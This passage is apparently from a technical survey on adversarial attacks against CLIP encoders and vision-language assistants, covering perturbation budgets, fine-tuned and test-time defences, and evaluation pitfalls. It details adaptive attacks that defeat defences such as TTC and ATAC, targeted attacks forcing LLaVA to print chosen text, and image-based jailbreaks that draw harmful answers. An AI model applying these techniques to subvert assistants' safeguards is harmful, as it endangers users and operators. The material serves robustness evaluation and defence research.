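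Convenience is a weaker explanation. The l_inf projection is exact and takes one line of code. The l_2 projection also computes a length and divides by it, but this takes almost no time compared with a pass through the image encoder. The l_1 projection is more awkward. It must find an amount to subtract from the size of every change, setting changes smaller than that amount to zero, so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. This may help explain why l_1 is so rare, but it can't explain the neglect of l_2.

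The best argument for l_inf is that it rules out conspicuous local changes. At 4/255, no pixel value moves by more than 1.6% of its range. An l_2 budget of 3 would let an attacker turn three black pixels white, or change a 10 by 10 patch by 44 of the 255 steps in each colour channel, which a person could easily see.

Still, l_inf matches human perception poorly. Faint noise of the same l_inf size may be invisible in a photograph of grass but visible in a clear sky. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but can change the pixel values along a sharp edge by almost the full range. Croce and colleagues note that pixel-based l_p distances in general capture similarity of meaning poorly, so switching to l_2 would not solve the problem.

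One could instead limit the perturbation by a learned measure of similarity, such as the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of the clean and altered images. Without an attack, ordinary CLIP agrees with human judgements on NIGHTS in more than 80% of cases. But this measure has the same weakness as the model under test. Perturbations that were small under both l_inf and l_2 reduced the agreement to zero, so a budget based on ordinary CLIP embeddings could rule out changes that nobody would notice.

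## How large the budget is and what it buys

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l_inf budget of ε = 1/255 is one step on that scale. Each stored value can drop by one, stay the same or rise by one. Even so, a 224 by 224 image has up to 3^150,528 allowed versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

| Budget | Share of the pixel range | A stored value of 128 can become | Extra contrast between neighbouring pixels |
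|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 127 to 129 | up to 2 steps |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 126 to 130 | up to 4 steps |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 124 to 132 | up to 8 steps |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | up to 16 steps |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 112 to 144 | up to 32 steps |

An attack can brighten one pixel and darken the next, so it can add contrast between them of up to twice the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues call perturbations of 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention, though this is their judgement and not a test result. At 8/255, a grainy texture tends to show in smooth areas such as a clear sky, and at 16/255 it is usually easy to see, though the subject of the photograph remains obvious.

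PGD can change a pixel value by a fraction of 1/255, but saving the result as an 8-bit file rounds every value to a multiple of 1/255. If the budget is also a multiple of 1/255, rounding never pushes a change over the budget. An attacker who has to deliver an 8-bit file gains nothing from a budget of 1.5/255 over one of 1/255, and can make no change at all with a budget below 1/255.

### Ordinary CLIP fails at the smallest budget

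Four groups have measured undefended CLIP at 1/255, with these average accuracies in percent.

| Test | Encoder | Attack | No attack | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 16 data sets | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, 13 data sets | ViT-B/32 | APGD, 100 steps for each of two losses | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, 15 data sets | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 20 steps | 66.2 | 6.2 |
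| Dong and colleagues, 15 data sets | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 20 steps | 64.9 | 7.2 |

Schlarmann and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.2% to 0.0% on ImageNet, which is not among their 13 data sets. Nie and colleagues report 0.0% accuracy for every group of data sets at a budget of 4/255.

In the test by Cui and colleagues, four easy data sets out of 15 account for about four fifths of the remaining accuracy. Accuracy is highest on STL-10, at 33.1%. STL-10 has only ten classes, most of them easy to tell apart, so the correct class tends to have a large lead. But Schlarmann and colleagues found 0.0% on STL-10 at 2/255 with a larger encoder, and Nie and colleagues found about 5% at 1/255. At this budget, results probably differ between papers more because of the attack than because of CLIP.

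Nearly all of CLIP's accuracy therefore disappears between a budget of 0 and 1/255. The median DeepFool perturbation that Wang, Jia and colleagues measured, 0.0008 to 0.0009, is less than a quarter of one 8-bit step, so an ordinary image file can't store it. Undefended encoders all score close to zero at the usual budgets, so those scores can't be used to rank them. A larger encoder doesn't help. On six general data sets at 1/255, Nie and colleagues measured 4.0% accuracy for both ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14.

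A larger budget can still help an attacker whose goal is harder than causing a wrong label. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence word for word, attacks at 2/255 succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 iterations and in all cases with 10,000. At 4/255, 500 iterations were always enough, so doubling the budget reduced the computation needed for complete success by up to 95%.

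### Accuracy as a function of the budget

For an image x that the model classifies correctly, let r(x) be the l_inf size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. For an image that the model already mislabels, r(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε > 0 is then

A(ε) = share of test images with r(x) > ε

A(ε) cannot rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The drop between two budgets is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation lies between them. A real attack may miss that perturbation, so measured accuracy is an upper limit on A(ε). If measured accuracy rises with the budget, that is a sign that the attack is missing perturbations that work.

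To first order, r(x) depends on two quantities. If the correct class leads its nearest rival k by m in cosine similarity, then

r(x) ≈ m / ‖∇(s_y − s_k)‖_1

The ratio r(x) is the predicted label's lead divided by the rate at which an l_inf attack can shrink it. If the lead is 0.05 and shrinks by 0.02 for each 1/255 of budget, the label holds at 1/255 and 2/255 but changes at 2.5/255. Adversarial fine-tuning can raise r(x) by widening the lead or by making the encoder less sensitive.

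Fine-tuned encoders have a curve worth measuring. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet with white-box APGD. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 |
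| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 |

Against FARE trained at 4/255, attacks succeed on about 18% of the images at 2/255 and on another 19% when the budget rises to 4/255. A third of the images withstand both attacks. The two TeCoA encoders perform almost equally at 2/255 but differ by seven points at 4/255, so a test at 2/255 alone would miss most of the benefit of the larger training budget.

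TeCoA leads FARE on ImageNet partly because only TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels. On the 13 other data sets, when both encoders are trained and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA averages 31.9% accuracy and FARE 32.4%.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the classes. When the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 is attacked at the same budget, its accuracy falls from 84.7% to 64.1% on CalTech, a collection of varied everyday objects, and from 63.8% to 12.7% on photographs of car models. The names of car models have similar text embeddings, so the correct class probably has a smaller lead over the others.

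### Testing above the training budget

Many fine-tuning papers train at 1/255 and also test at larger budgets. Cui and colleagues did this for AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning), which trains the encoder on attacked images to match a softened version of the class probabilities that the original CLIP gives for the clean images. Dong and colleagues did the same for their hierarchical method, which trains on broad and narrow class names together. Both groups used 20-step PGD and averaged over 15 data sets.

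| Encoder, trained at 1/255 | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (tested by Cui and colleagues) | 56.9 | 38.5 | 22.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| TGA-ZSR (tested by Cui and colleagues) | 55.1 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 10.3 |
| AGFT | 61.4 | 46.6 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 8.9 |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 9.9 |

Beyond the training budget, each additional 1/255 removes between 35% and 47% of the remaining accuracy. Training at 1/255 penalises wrong labels only within that limit, so it does not directly prevent the label from changing at 1.5/255. Some robustness remains beyond the limit because the scores change gradually, so an image whose correct class still scores well above the others at 1/255 needs a larger perturbation before its label changes.

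This carry-over varies between methods, and testing only at the training budget doesn't show it. Schlarmann and colleagues compared three ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255: the original TeCoA, their own retrained version and FARE. On the 13 data sets other than ImageNet, all three averaged about 38% accuracy under attack at 1/255. At 4/255, the two TeCoA encoders kept 9.8% and 9.6%, while FARE kept only 2.9%. FARE was also the most accurate on clean images, at 60.5% compared with 50.3% and 53.1%. Similarly, in the table above, AGFT leads TGA-ZSR by almost six points at 1/255 but trails it at 4/255.

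Training at the larger budget helps, but it costs clean accuracy.

| Method | Training budget | No attack | Tested at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGFT | 1/255 | 61.4 | 8.9 |
| AGFT | 4/255 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Hierarchical method | 1/255 | 62.1 | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical method | 4/255 | 38.8 | 19.0 |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of all images carries a perturbation of 4/255 and the rest are clean. With AGFT, training at 4/255 loses 11.9 points on the clean images and gains 16.1 on the attacked ones, so it comes out ahead only if

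16.1 q > 11.9 (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 42%. For the hierarchical method, the threshold is about 72%. Few services would see attacks on so many of their images, though a service may care far more about an error that someone has planned than about an ordinary one.

Training at a larger budget can also fail. When Cui and colleagues trained PMG-AFT at 4/255, it scored 34.6% on clean images and 6.7% under attack at 4/255, both lower than when they trained it at 1/255. Dong and colleagues got 17.0% under attack with the same method and training budget, so the failure probably came from other training settings.

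Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far an attack at 4/255 moves the embedding. The table gives the squared distance, averaged over 500 ImageNet images, from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
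| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |

The larger training budget moves FARE's clean embeddings further from the originals but keeps its attacked embeddings closer to them, the same trade-off as in the accuracy figures. TeCoA's embeddings are far from the originals even without an attack, because its training doesn't require the encoder to preserve them.

Exceeding the training budget helps an attacker less when the goal is very specific. When the goal was to make LLaVA print a chosen sentence, attacks at 4/255 succeeded in 3 of 150 cases against FARE and 5 of 150 against TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Attacks at the same budget reduced that FARE encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 74.2% to 16.6%.

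### Where the attack spends its budget

A perturbation of 1/255 has little effect on the loss unless its pixel changes all push the loss in the same direction. A sign step changes the loss about 310 times as much as random signs of the same size typically do, according to the Gaussian estimate used to compare norms. In the earlier example, the sign step at 1/255 lowered a cosine similarity by 0.059, so random signs would typically change it by about 0.0002. Nie and colleagues' test agrees with this, since Gaussian noise with an l_inf size of 4/255 hardly affected how CLIP embedded 1,000 ImageNet images.

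As the images in the same test were blurred more strongly, the embeddings of clean and noisy images changed slowly, while those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at a budget of 1/255. The attack's effect therefore depends on fine detail that blurring removes.

This fits the finding that the middle and high spatial frequencies hold about 90% of the energy in CLIP's adversarial gradients. Nie and colleagues also restricted a label-free attack to one frequency band at a time. At small budgets, perturbations in the lowest band barely moved the embedding, but those in higher bands moved it a long way.

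Most frequencies in an image are not low, so a figure of 90% is weaker evidence than it sounds for Nie and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP is biased towards middle and high frequencies. If "low" means within 40 units of the centre of the spectrum, the radius of CSR's blur filter, the low band contains only about 10% of the frequencies in a 224 by 224 image (π · 40² out of 224²). A gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would then also have about 90% of its energy outside the low band. The gradient does still differ from a photograph, which has most of its energy in the low frequencies that form its large shapes.

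The attack tests are better evidence that CLIP is less sensitive to low frequencies. If the low band holds 10% of the squared gradient, an l_2 attack confined to that band raises the loss about a third as fast (√0.1) as an unrestricted attack, so it would need about three times the budget. Under l_inf, Nie and colleagues found a factor of eight (16/255 against 2/255). The first-order estimate for l_2 doesn't transfer exactly to l_inf, but the gap suggests that the number of frequencies in the band doesn't fully explain the larger budget.

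Their theoretical argument is weaker. It approximates the encoder by a linear map J near the blurred image, writes P for the filter that keeps only fine detail, and considers a force that pulls the image's embedding towards that of its blurred copy. The dot product of this force with the perturbation δ is approximately

−‖J P δ‖² < 0

so the pull towards the blurred image opposes the attack. But the derivation already assumes that δ consists mostly of fine detail, so it can't explain why attacks prefer such detail.

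Coarse changes can also fool CLIP if they are large enough. Nie and colleagues also ran an attack that adjusts the colours of the whole image with one curve per colour channel, without a small l_inf limit. It cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%. Blurring doesn't remove such a change, and CSR raised the accuracy to only 3.7%.

### The exponential misalignment account

The first-order argument explains how 150,528 tiny changes can add up to a large one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why a wrong answer is always so close. They consider the set of all images that a model confidently assigns to a concept, which they call the concept's perceptual manifold. For CLIP and a text t, it contains every image with

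cos( f(x), g(t) ) ≥ 0.6

This is a strict threshold. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against a short description of what they show, and white noise scores about 0.25.

To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until the similarity reaches 0.6. They then estimate the dimension of the samples, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. One estimate is the participation ratio:

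d_PR = ( Σ_j λ_j )² / Σ_j λ_j²

The λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The second estimate, 2NN, compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Its values for CLIP are only lower bounds.

| Images | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one kind of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
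| Images that CLIP's ViT-B/32 matches with the text | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The largest possible dimension is 150,528. The results were the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a meaningless string of letters, and all the sampled images looked like noise to a person. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that CLIP confidently accepts exponentially more images for a concept than people do, which is the "exponential misalignment" of the title.

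To connect dimension with distance, they model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to its boundary is about

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each direction that the ellipsoid lacks, the image and the ellipsoid are at two unrelated positions between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. As d grows, fewer such directions remain. For images of CIFAR-10 size, where D is 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

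If this account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an undefended network and about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 or so for real images. The sets of the most robust networks were also furthest from random starting images, and a few samples from their lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Robust ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

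There is less evidence for CLIP itself. Salvatore and colleagues measured the high dimension in ordinary CLIP but not in fine-tuned encoders such as TeCoA and FARE, so the link between dimension and robustness is still untested in those encoders. Comparing encoders trained at 2/255 and 4/255 would be a natural next step.

The ellipsoid model doesn't predict the size of real perturbations either. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the longest perturbation that l_inf 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image has an l_2 length of 1.74. The model shows how distance can shrink as dimension grows, but it doesn't explain why 1/255 is enough to attack CLIP.

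The high measured dimension may also be partly a result of the encoder's sensitivity rather than its cause. The samples start as random noise, which varies in nearly every possible direction. If an encoder is so sensitive that a short move from the noise reaches the threshold, the final samples will remain close to their starting points and vary in nearly as many directions. That would explain why the meaningless text gave the same result as real descriptions.

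### Why attacks on assistants use larger budgets

A small budget matters most when the attacker has to deceive someone who will see the image. In jailbreaking, users try to make an assistant answer harmful requests that it should refuse. They supply the image themselves, so they don't need to hide the changes. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore tested LLaVA with much larger budgets. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 40 prompts.

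| LLaVA's image encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The fine-tuned encoders resisted attacks with budgets up to 32/255, eight times their training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreaking attacks may appear.

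Transfer attacks need large budgets for a different reason. An attacker who can't differentiate the target model has to use the gradient signs of another model, and many of these will be wrong for the target. Suppose a share a of the signs is right, and the right and wrong ones are equally important. To first order, the perturbation then changes the target's loss by

ε (2a − 1) ‖g‖_1

where g is the target's own gradient. With a = 0.5 the right and wrong changes cancel. With a = 0.5625 the attack is one eighth as effective as a white-box attack, so a transfer attack at 16/255 has the effect of a white-box attack at 2/255. A larger budget can thus make up for a poor match between the models, at the price of a more visible perturbation.

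A smaller budget is enough for an attack to transfer between models that share an image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations of 4/255 on OpenFlamingo and showed the images to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, compared with 3.1 for perturbations computed on LLaVA itself. When LLaVA used FARE encoders, the transferred images barely lowered its score.

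Nie and colleagues used 16/255 in both of their tests on assistants. For LLaVA they ran V-Attack, which computes the perturbation on the same version of CLIP that LLaVA contains. On a scale where clean images score 100, captioning fell to 21.3 and question answering to 22.6. Qwen2.5-VL is a harder target because its developers trained its image encoder themselves, but M-Attack still reduced its captioning accuracy to 18.0%. Nie and colleagues give no figure for clean images, but the model reached 57.0% with CSR, so the attack probably lowered its accuracy by at least 39 points.

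## How weak attacks make a model look robust

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because an attack can miss perturbations that work. It exceeds the true robust accuracy A(ε) by the share of images that the attack could have changed but didn't:

measured accuracy = A(ε) + share missed by the attack

Suppose a model labels 70% of clean images correctly, and 30% of all images stay correctly labelled under every perturbation within the budget. The other 40% are vulnerable. An attack that succeeds on three quarters of the vulnerable images leaves a measured accuracy of 40%. If a new defence makes the same attack succeed on only half of them, the measured accuracy rises to 50%, even though 40% of images are still vulnerable. A published gain in robust accuracy can therefore mean that fewer images are vulnerable or that the attack succeeds on a smaller share of them, and readers can't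 tell which from the accuracy alone.

### Too little optimisation

An attack that stops too early can make a model look robust. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make undefended LLaVA print a chosen sentence at a budget of 2/255, attacks with 500 iterations often failed, while those with 10,000 always succeeded. With 500 iterations, the attack worked on all 25 images for one of the six target sentences but on only 7 for the hardest. Someone who had run only the shorter attack on the hardest sentence would have concluded that LLaVA resists almost three quarters of such attacks.

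The captioning tests show a larger error that is harder to notice. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their staged attack, which starts at half precision and finishes at single precision, with an older attack that uses single precision throughout. The table gives OpenFlamingo's captioning scores on 200 COCO images. The FARE encoder was trained at 4/255.

| Image encoder | Budget | Older attack | Staged attack |
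|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| CLIP | 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |

With this FARE encoder, OpenFlamingo scores about 74 on clean images. At a perturbation of 2/255, the older attack lowers that score by less than a tenth, but the staged attack lowers it by more than half.

Higher precision can't explain this, since the older attack already used it. The staged attack makes several attempts on each image and builds on the most successful one. It first runs 100 iterations against each of the image's five correct captions and sets the image aside once its score falls below 10. It then attacks the remaining images again at single precision, using the caption whose attack did the most damage and starting from the perturbation already found for it.

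Both attacks look adequate on undefended CLIP, where they differ by less than five points. Breaking an undefended model is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong enough to test a robust one. The evaluator should add iterations and restarts until accuracy on the defended model stops falling. Even then, the attack may not be strong enough, because PGD with a fixed step size can level off too early, as Croce and Hein found.

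### A weak loss

An attack can also be weak because of its loss. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the TeCoA paper used the untargeted DLR loss, which is weaker than the targeted version they use.

TeCoA's original figures may therefore be somewhat too high, and comparing them with FARE's would favour TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues avoided this by running their own attack on the original TeCoA weights. Copying a baseline's robust accuracy from an earlier paper mixes differences between the attacks with differences between the models.

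### Gradients from the wrong model

A strong attack can still fail if its gradients come from a different model. This may be why FARE lost only two points of ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 in the tests by Nie and colleagues but 37 points in the white-box tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. The difference in the encoders' architectures (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) is unlikely to explain the gap, because a FARE encoder with a third architecture, ViT-B/32, lost 36 points in the white-box tests, falling from 51.1% to 14.8%.

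The results for TeCoA also suggest that Nie and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original CLIP and tested every model on the same perturbed images. On photographs of aircraft, TeCoA scored 5.2% without an attack and 7.9% under PGD at 1/255. An attack that follows TeCoA's own gradients should hardly ever correct the model's mistakes, but a perturbation made for another model could do so by chance. This evidence isn't conclusive, since differences in training or in the choice of test images could also have affected the scores.

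Schlarmann and colleagues measured how large such a mismatch can be. They made adversarial images at 4/255 against each assistant with its original CLIP encoder, then replaced the encoder with FARE and tested the assistant on the same images. The table compares these captioning scores with scores on images made against the FARE version.

| Assistant with a FARE encoder | Clean images | Images made against the CLIP version | Images made against the FARE version |
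|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 74.1 | 79.9 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

The mismatched images cause no visible drop in scores. The scores are even higher than on clean images, probably because the clean scores cover the whole test set and the attack scores cover only 500 images. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would conclude that FARE is immune to attack at this budget.

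Testing with images made on another model is legitimate if the evaluator calls it a transfer attack. It measures robustness against an attacker who has only the original CLIP. But anyone can download the FARE weights, so an attacker who knows that a service uses FARE can compute the model's gradients directly.

### TTC and attacks that ignore the defence

Computing the attack on plain CLIP and then applying a test-time defence creates the same mismatch. The defence leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but it is part of the system that classifies the image, and the attack's gradients are computed without it.

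One example is test-time counterattacks (TTC), introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025). The method builds on the observation that attacked images are "falsely stable", meaning that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. TTC handles an incoming image x as follows.

1. It adds random noise n of up to 4/255 and computes τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, the relative shift of the embedding.
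2. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and passes it on with only the noise added.
3. Otherwise it takes a few PGD steps that maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, which drives the embedding away from where the attacker left it.
4. It adds a weighted average of the perturbations from all the steps to the image. With two steps, the weights are 0.02 for the initial noise, 0.12 for the first step and 0.87 for the second.

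In the third step, the defender runs an attack without using labels. Its loss does not direct the embedding towards the correct class, so the step relies on the embedding ending up in a better position than before.

Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and gradients but not what the user does to the image afterwards. Against such an attacker using ten steps of PGD at 4/255, their counterattack, TTC, raised average accuracy over 16 data sets from 0.1% to 20.6%. They also applied TTC to adversarially fine-tuned encoders. At 1/255, it raised FARE's accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, again against an attacker who didn't know about the counterattack.

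A better optimiser alone can remove most of this apparent robustness. Nie and colleagues tested TTC at 4/255 on six general data sets, where it kept 14.7% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 0.6% under AutoAttack's APGD. Neither attack is designed specifically for TTC. APGD may move the embedding so far into the wrong region that a few counterattack steps can't bring it back. Xing and colleagues themselves found that TTC needs more of these steps against stronger attacks.

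An adaptive attack goes further and includes the defence in the loss. Xing and colleagues describe one in their appendix. If φ(x) stands for the image after the counterattack, the attacker solves

maximise L( f(φ(x + δ)), y ) over the allowed perturbations δ

Computing φ exactly would mean running the whole counterattack inside every attack step, so they approximate it with one step of size η from random noise δ⁰:

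φ(x) ≈ x + δ⁰ + η ∇_δ ‖ f(x + δ⁰) − f(x) ‖

The attacker then looks for a perturbation that still produces a wrong label after TTC has pushed the embedding away.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, test an attack of this kind. Their version also lowers the noise-induced shift τ, so that TTC treats the image as attacked and starts the counterattack that the perturbation anticipates. At a budget of 4/255, it reduced TTC's average accuracy on six data sets from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.1%. A variant that instead raises τ, so that TTC leaves the image alone, reduced it to 2.4%. (These averages are calculated from the individual results, because the paper's printed averages don't match them.) The test put TTC at some disadvantage, since Su and Balogh gave its counterattack a budget of 2/255, half of what Xing and colleagues use. But the remaining accuracy is so low that the full budget would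 have to raise it a great deal to make TTC robust.

Under the original assumption, TTC's value as a defence depends on secrecy, but its code is public. The assumption can still be justified, because a company might keep its defence secret and many attackers won't study it.

### ATAC and attacks that give away the label

Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), changes the embedding and leaves the pixels alone. It encodes the received image and five altered views of it: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. Such changes tend to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, so the embeddings of the views should lie closer to where the clean image would be. For each view x_i, ATAC computes the difference

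d_i = f(x) − f(x_i)

and averages the five to get d̄. It then checks how well they agree:

τ = average of cos(d_i, d̄)

For a clean image, the differences point in various directions. For an attacked one, they mostly share a direction, because each view has lost part of the same adversarial shift. If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding a long way along this shared direction, by seven times the average difference. (The printed formula adds 7d̄, which would move the embedding away from the views and so strengthen the attack. The sign is probably a slip, since the method makes sense only if the correction runs towards the views.)

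ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 data sets under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, compared with 60.2% on clean images. On CIFAR-100 it labelled 52.7% of the clean images correctly and 86.3% of the attacked ones.

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The attacker may always choose δ = 0, so an image that the system mislabels without an attack can't count as robust. If the measured accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attack was making the images easier to classify.

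Su and Balogh explain how an untargeted attack can pass the correct label on to the defender. The attacker uses the label to compute the perturbation. In the gradient of cross-entropy, the correct text has a negative weight, so the embedding moves away from that text. A defence such as ATAC estimates this movement and reverses it, which gives a vector pointing back towards the correct text. ATAC can then correctly classify even images that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

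They tested this idea by changing how much the attack depends on the label. The table gives average accuracy on six data sets. The budget is 4/255 except in the second row.

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Label-free PGD | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

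Stopping the attack early makes it no less effective against plain CLIP but lowers ATAC's accuracy by 27 points, because a shorter movement carries less information about the correct label. An attack towards a chosen class lowers ATAC's accuracy by 46 points. Its loss rewards movement towards a wrong text, so reversing that movement leads less reliably to the correct one.

Su and Balogh cite the second row in support of their explanation, since a larger budget lets the attack put more label information into the image. The row also shows how badly the attack fails. A budget of 127.5/255 is half the pixel range, enough to turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. ATAC uses fixed rotations, so it gives that grey image one label, which can be correct for only one class. True robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Measured accuracy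 was 98.3% and 95.1%, so PGD missed a successful perturbation on at least 88% and 94% of the images. Running an attack with a huge budget is an easy way to test it, because the attack must be broken if accuracy doesn't fall to chance.

Su and Balogh conclude that ATAC remains the best available defence even without this flaw, but their comparison uses different attacks for different defences. ATAC's strongest competitor, R-TPT, adapts the text prompts to each image and averages 32.6% accuracy on the same six data sets under ordinary PGD. ATAC's lead over R-TPT shrinks from 49 points to 3 when only ATAC faces the targeted attack. R-TPT might lose accuracy under that attack too, so both would have to be tested against it to show which is better.

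They also wrote two adaptive attacks on ATAC. A hard threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so both attacks replace it with a smooth one:

g = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−40 (τ − 0.85)) )

At τ = 0.80 this applies 12% of the correction, and at τ = 0.90 it applies 88%. One attack raises both τ and the classification loss after the correction, so that ATAC applies a correction that the perturbation is optimized to withstand. The other lowers τ while raising the loss on plain CLIP, so that ATAC makes no correction. On the six data sets used for TTC, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 79.7% under ordinary PGD to 7.7% under the first attack and 24.6% under the second.

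ATAC does better than TTC here, but these attacks ran for only ten steps, and more steps would probably lower the 7.7% further. Attacking ATAC takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC, which Su and Balogh count in ATAC's favour. This is a small obstacle, since even a hundred steps would take under seven seconds per image at the same rate.

The defence CSR shows the same warning sign as ATAC. Nie and colleagues report that its accuracy rises from 22.7% on clean photographs of aircraft to 31.2% under PGD at 1/255, and from 63.0% to 66.3% on SUN397, a collection of scenes. These increases also suggest that adversarial images carry information about direction that the defence can use.

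### Checking without gradients

Some defences defeat PGD only because the gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a defence cleans the image embedding before comparing it with the texts. If its code blocks backpropagation from the cleaned embedding to the pixels, the attacker's gradient is zero or doesn't match the system's real behaviour. PGD then can't use the gradient to find adversarial images, even though the system may be as fragile as before.

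Square Attack can expose this because it needs only the system's scores, so blocking the gradient doesn't affect it. It starts by adding stripes that put each pixel value ε above or below the original. It then picks a square region at random, sets each colour channel in the square to ε above or below the original, and runs the system again to get new scores. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

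A gradient attack on a working model should usually beat a random search such as Square Attack, so if Square Attack succeeds on many images where PGD failed, the gradients are faulty. If it succeeds on no new images, the gradients may be fine, or random search may be too slow among 150,528 pixel values. If the defence is randomised, a square may seem to help only because of a lucky draw. The attacker can average the scores over several draws, and a gradient attack can average its gradients in the same way, which is called expectation over transformation.

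Square Attack must query the complete defended system. Su and Balogh ran an extended AutoAttack that includes Square Attack. Under it, ATAC's average accuracy was 59.3% at 1/255 and 60.2% at 4/255, although accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget. On CIFAR-100, ATAC's accuracy was 57.5% at 4/255 under this suite of six attacks, but 5.8% under the ten-step adaptive attack.

A plausible reason is that the suite attacked plain CLIP. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. Against plain CLIP, the first attack would succeed on almost every image, leaving few or no images for Square Attack, which is gradient-free. A gradient-free attack can therefore appear in the list of tests without ever having run against the defence.

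### What a result has to state

Published accuracies for FARE at a budget of 4/255 range from 3.7% to 48.3%.

| Test | Encoder | Fine-tuning images | Attack | No attack | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 16 data sets | ViT-B/32 | Tiny ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | 46.2 | 3.7 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, 13 data sets | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | APGD, 100 steps for each of two losses | 48.6 | 21.9 |
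| Schlarmann and colleagues, 13 data sets | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | APGD, 100 steps for each of two losses | 61.1 | 32.4 |
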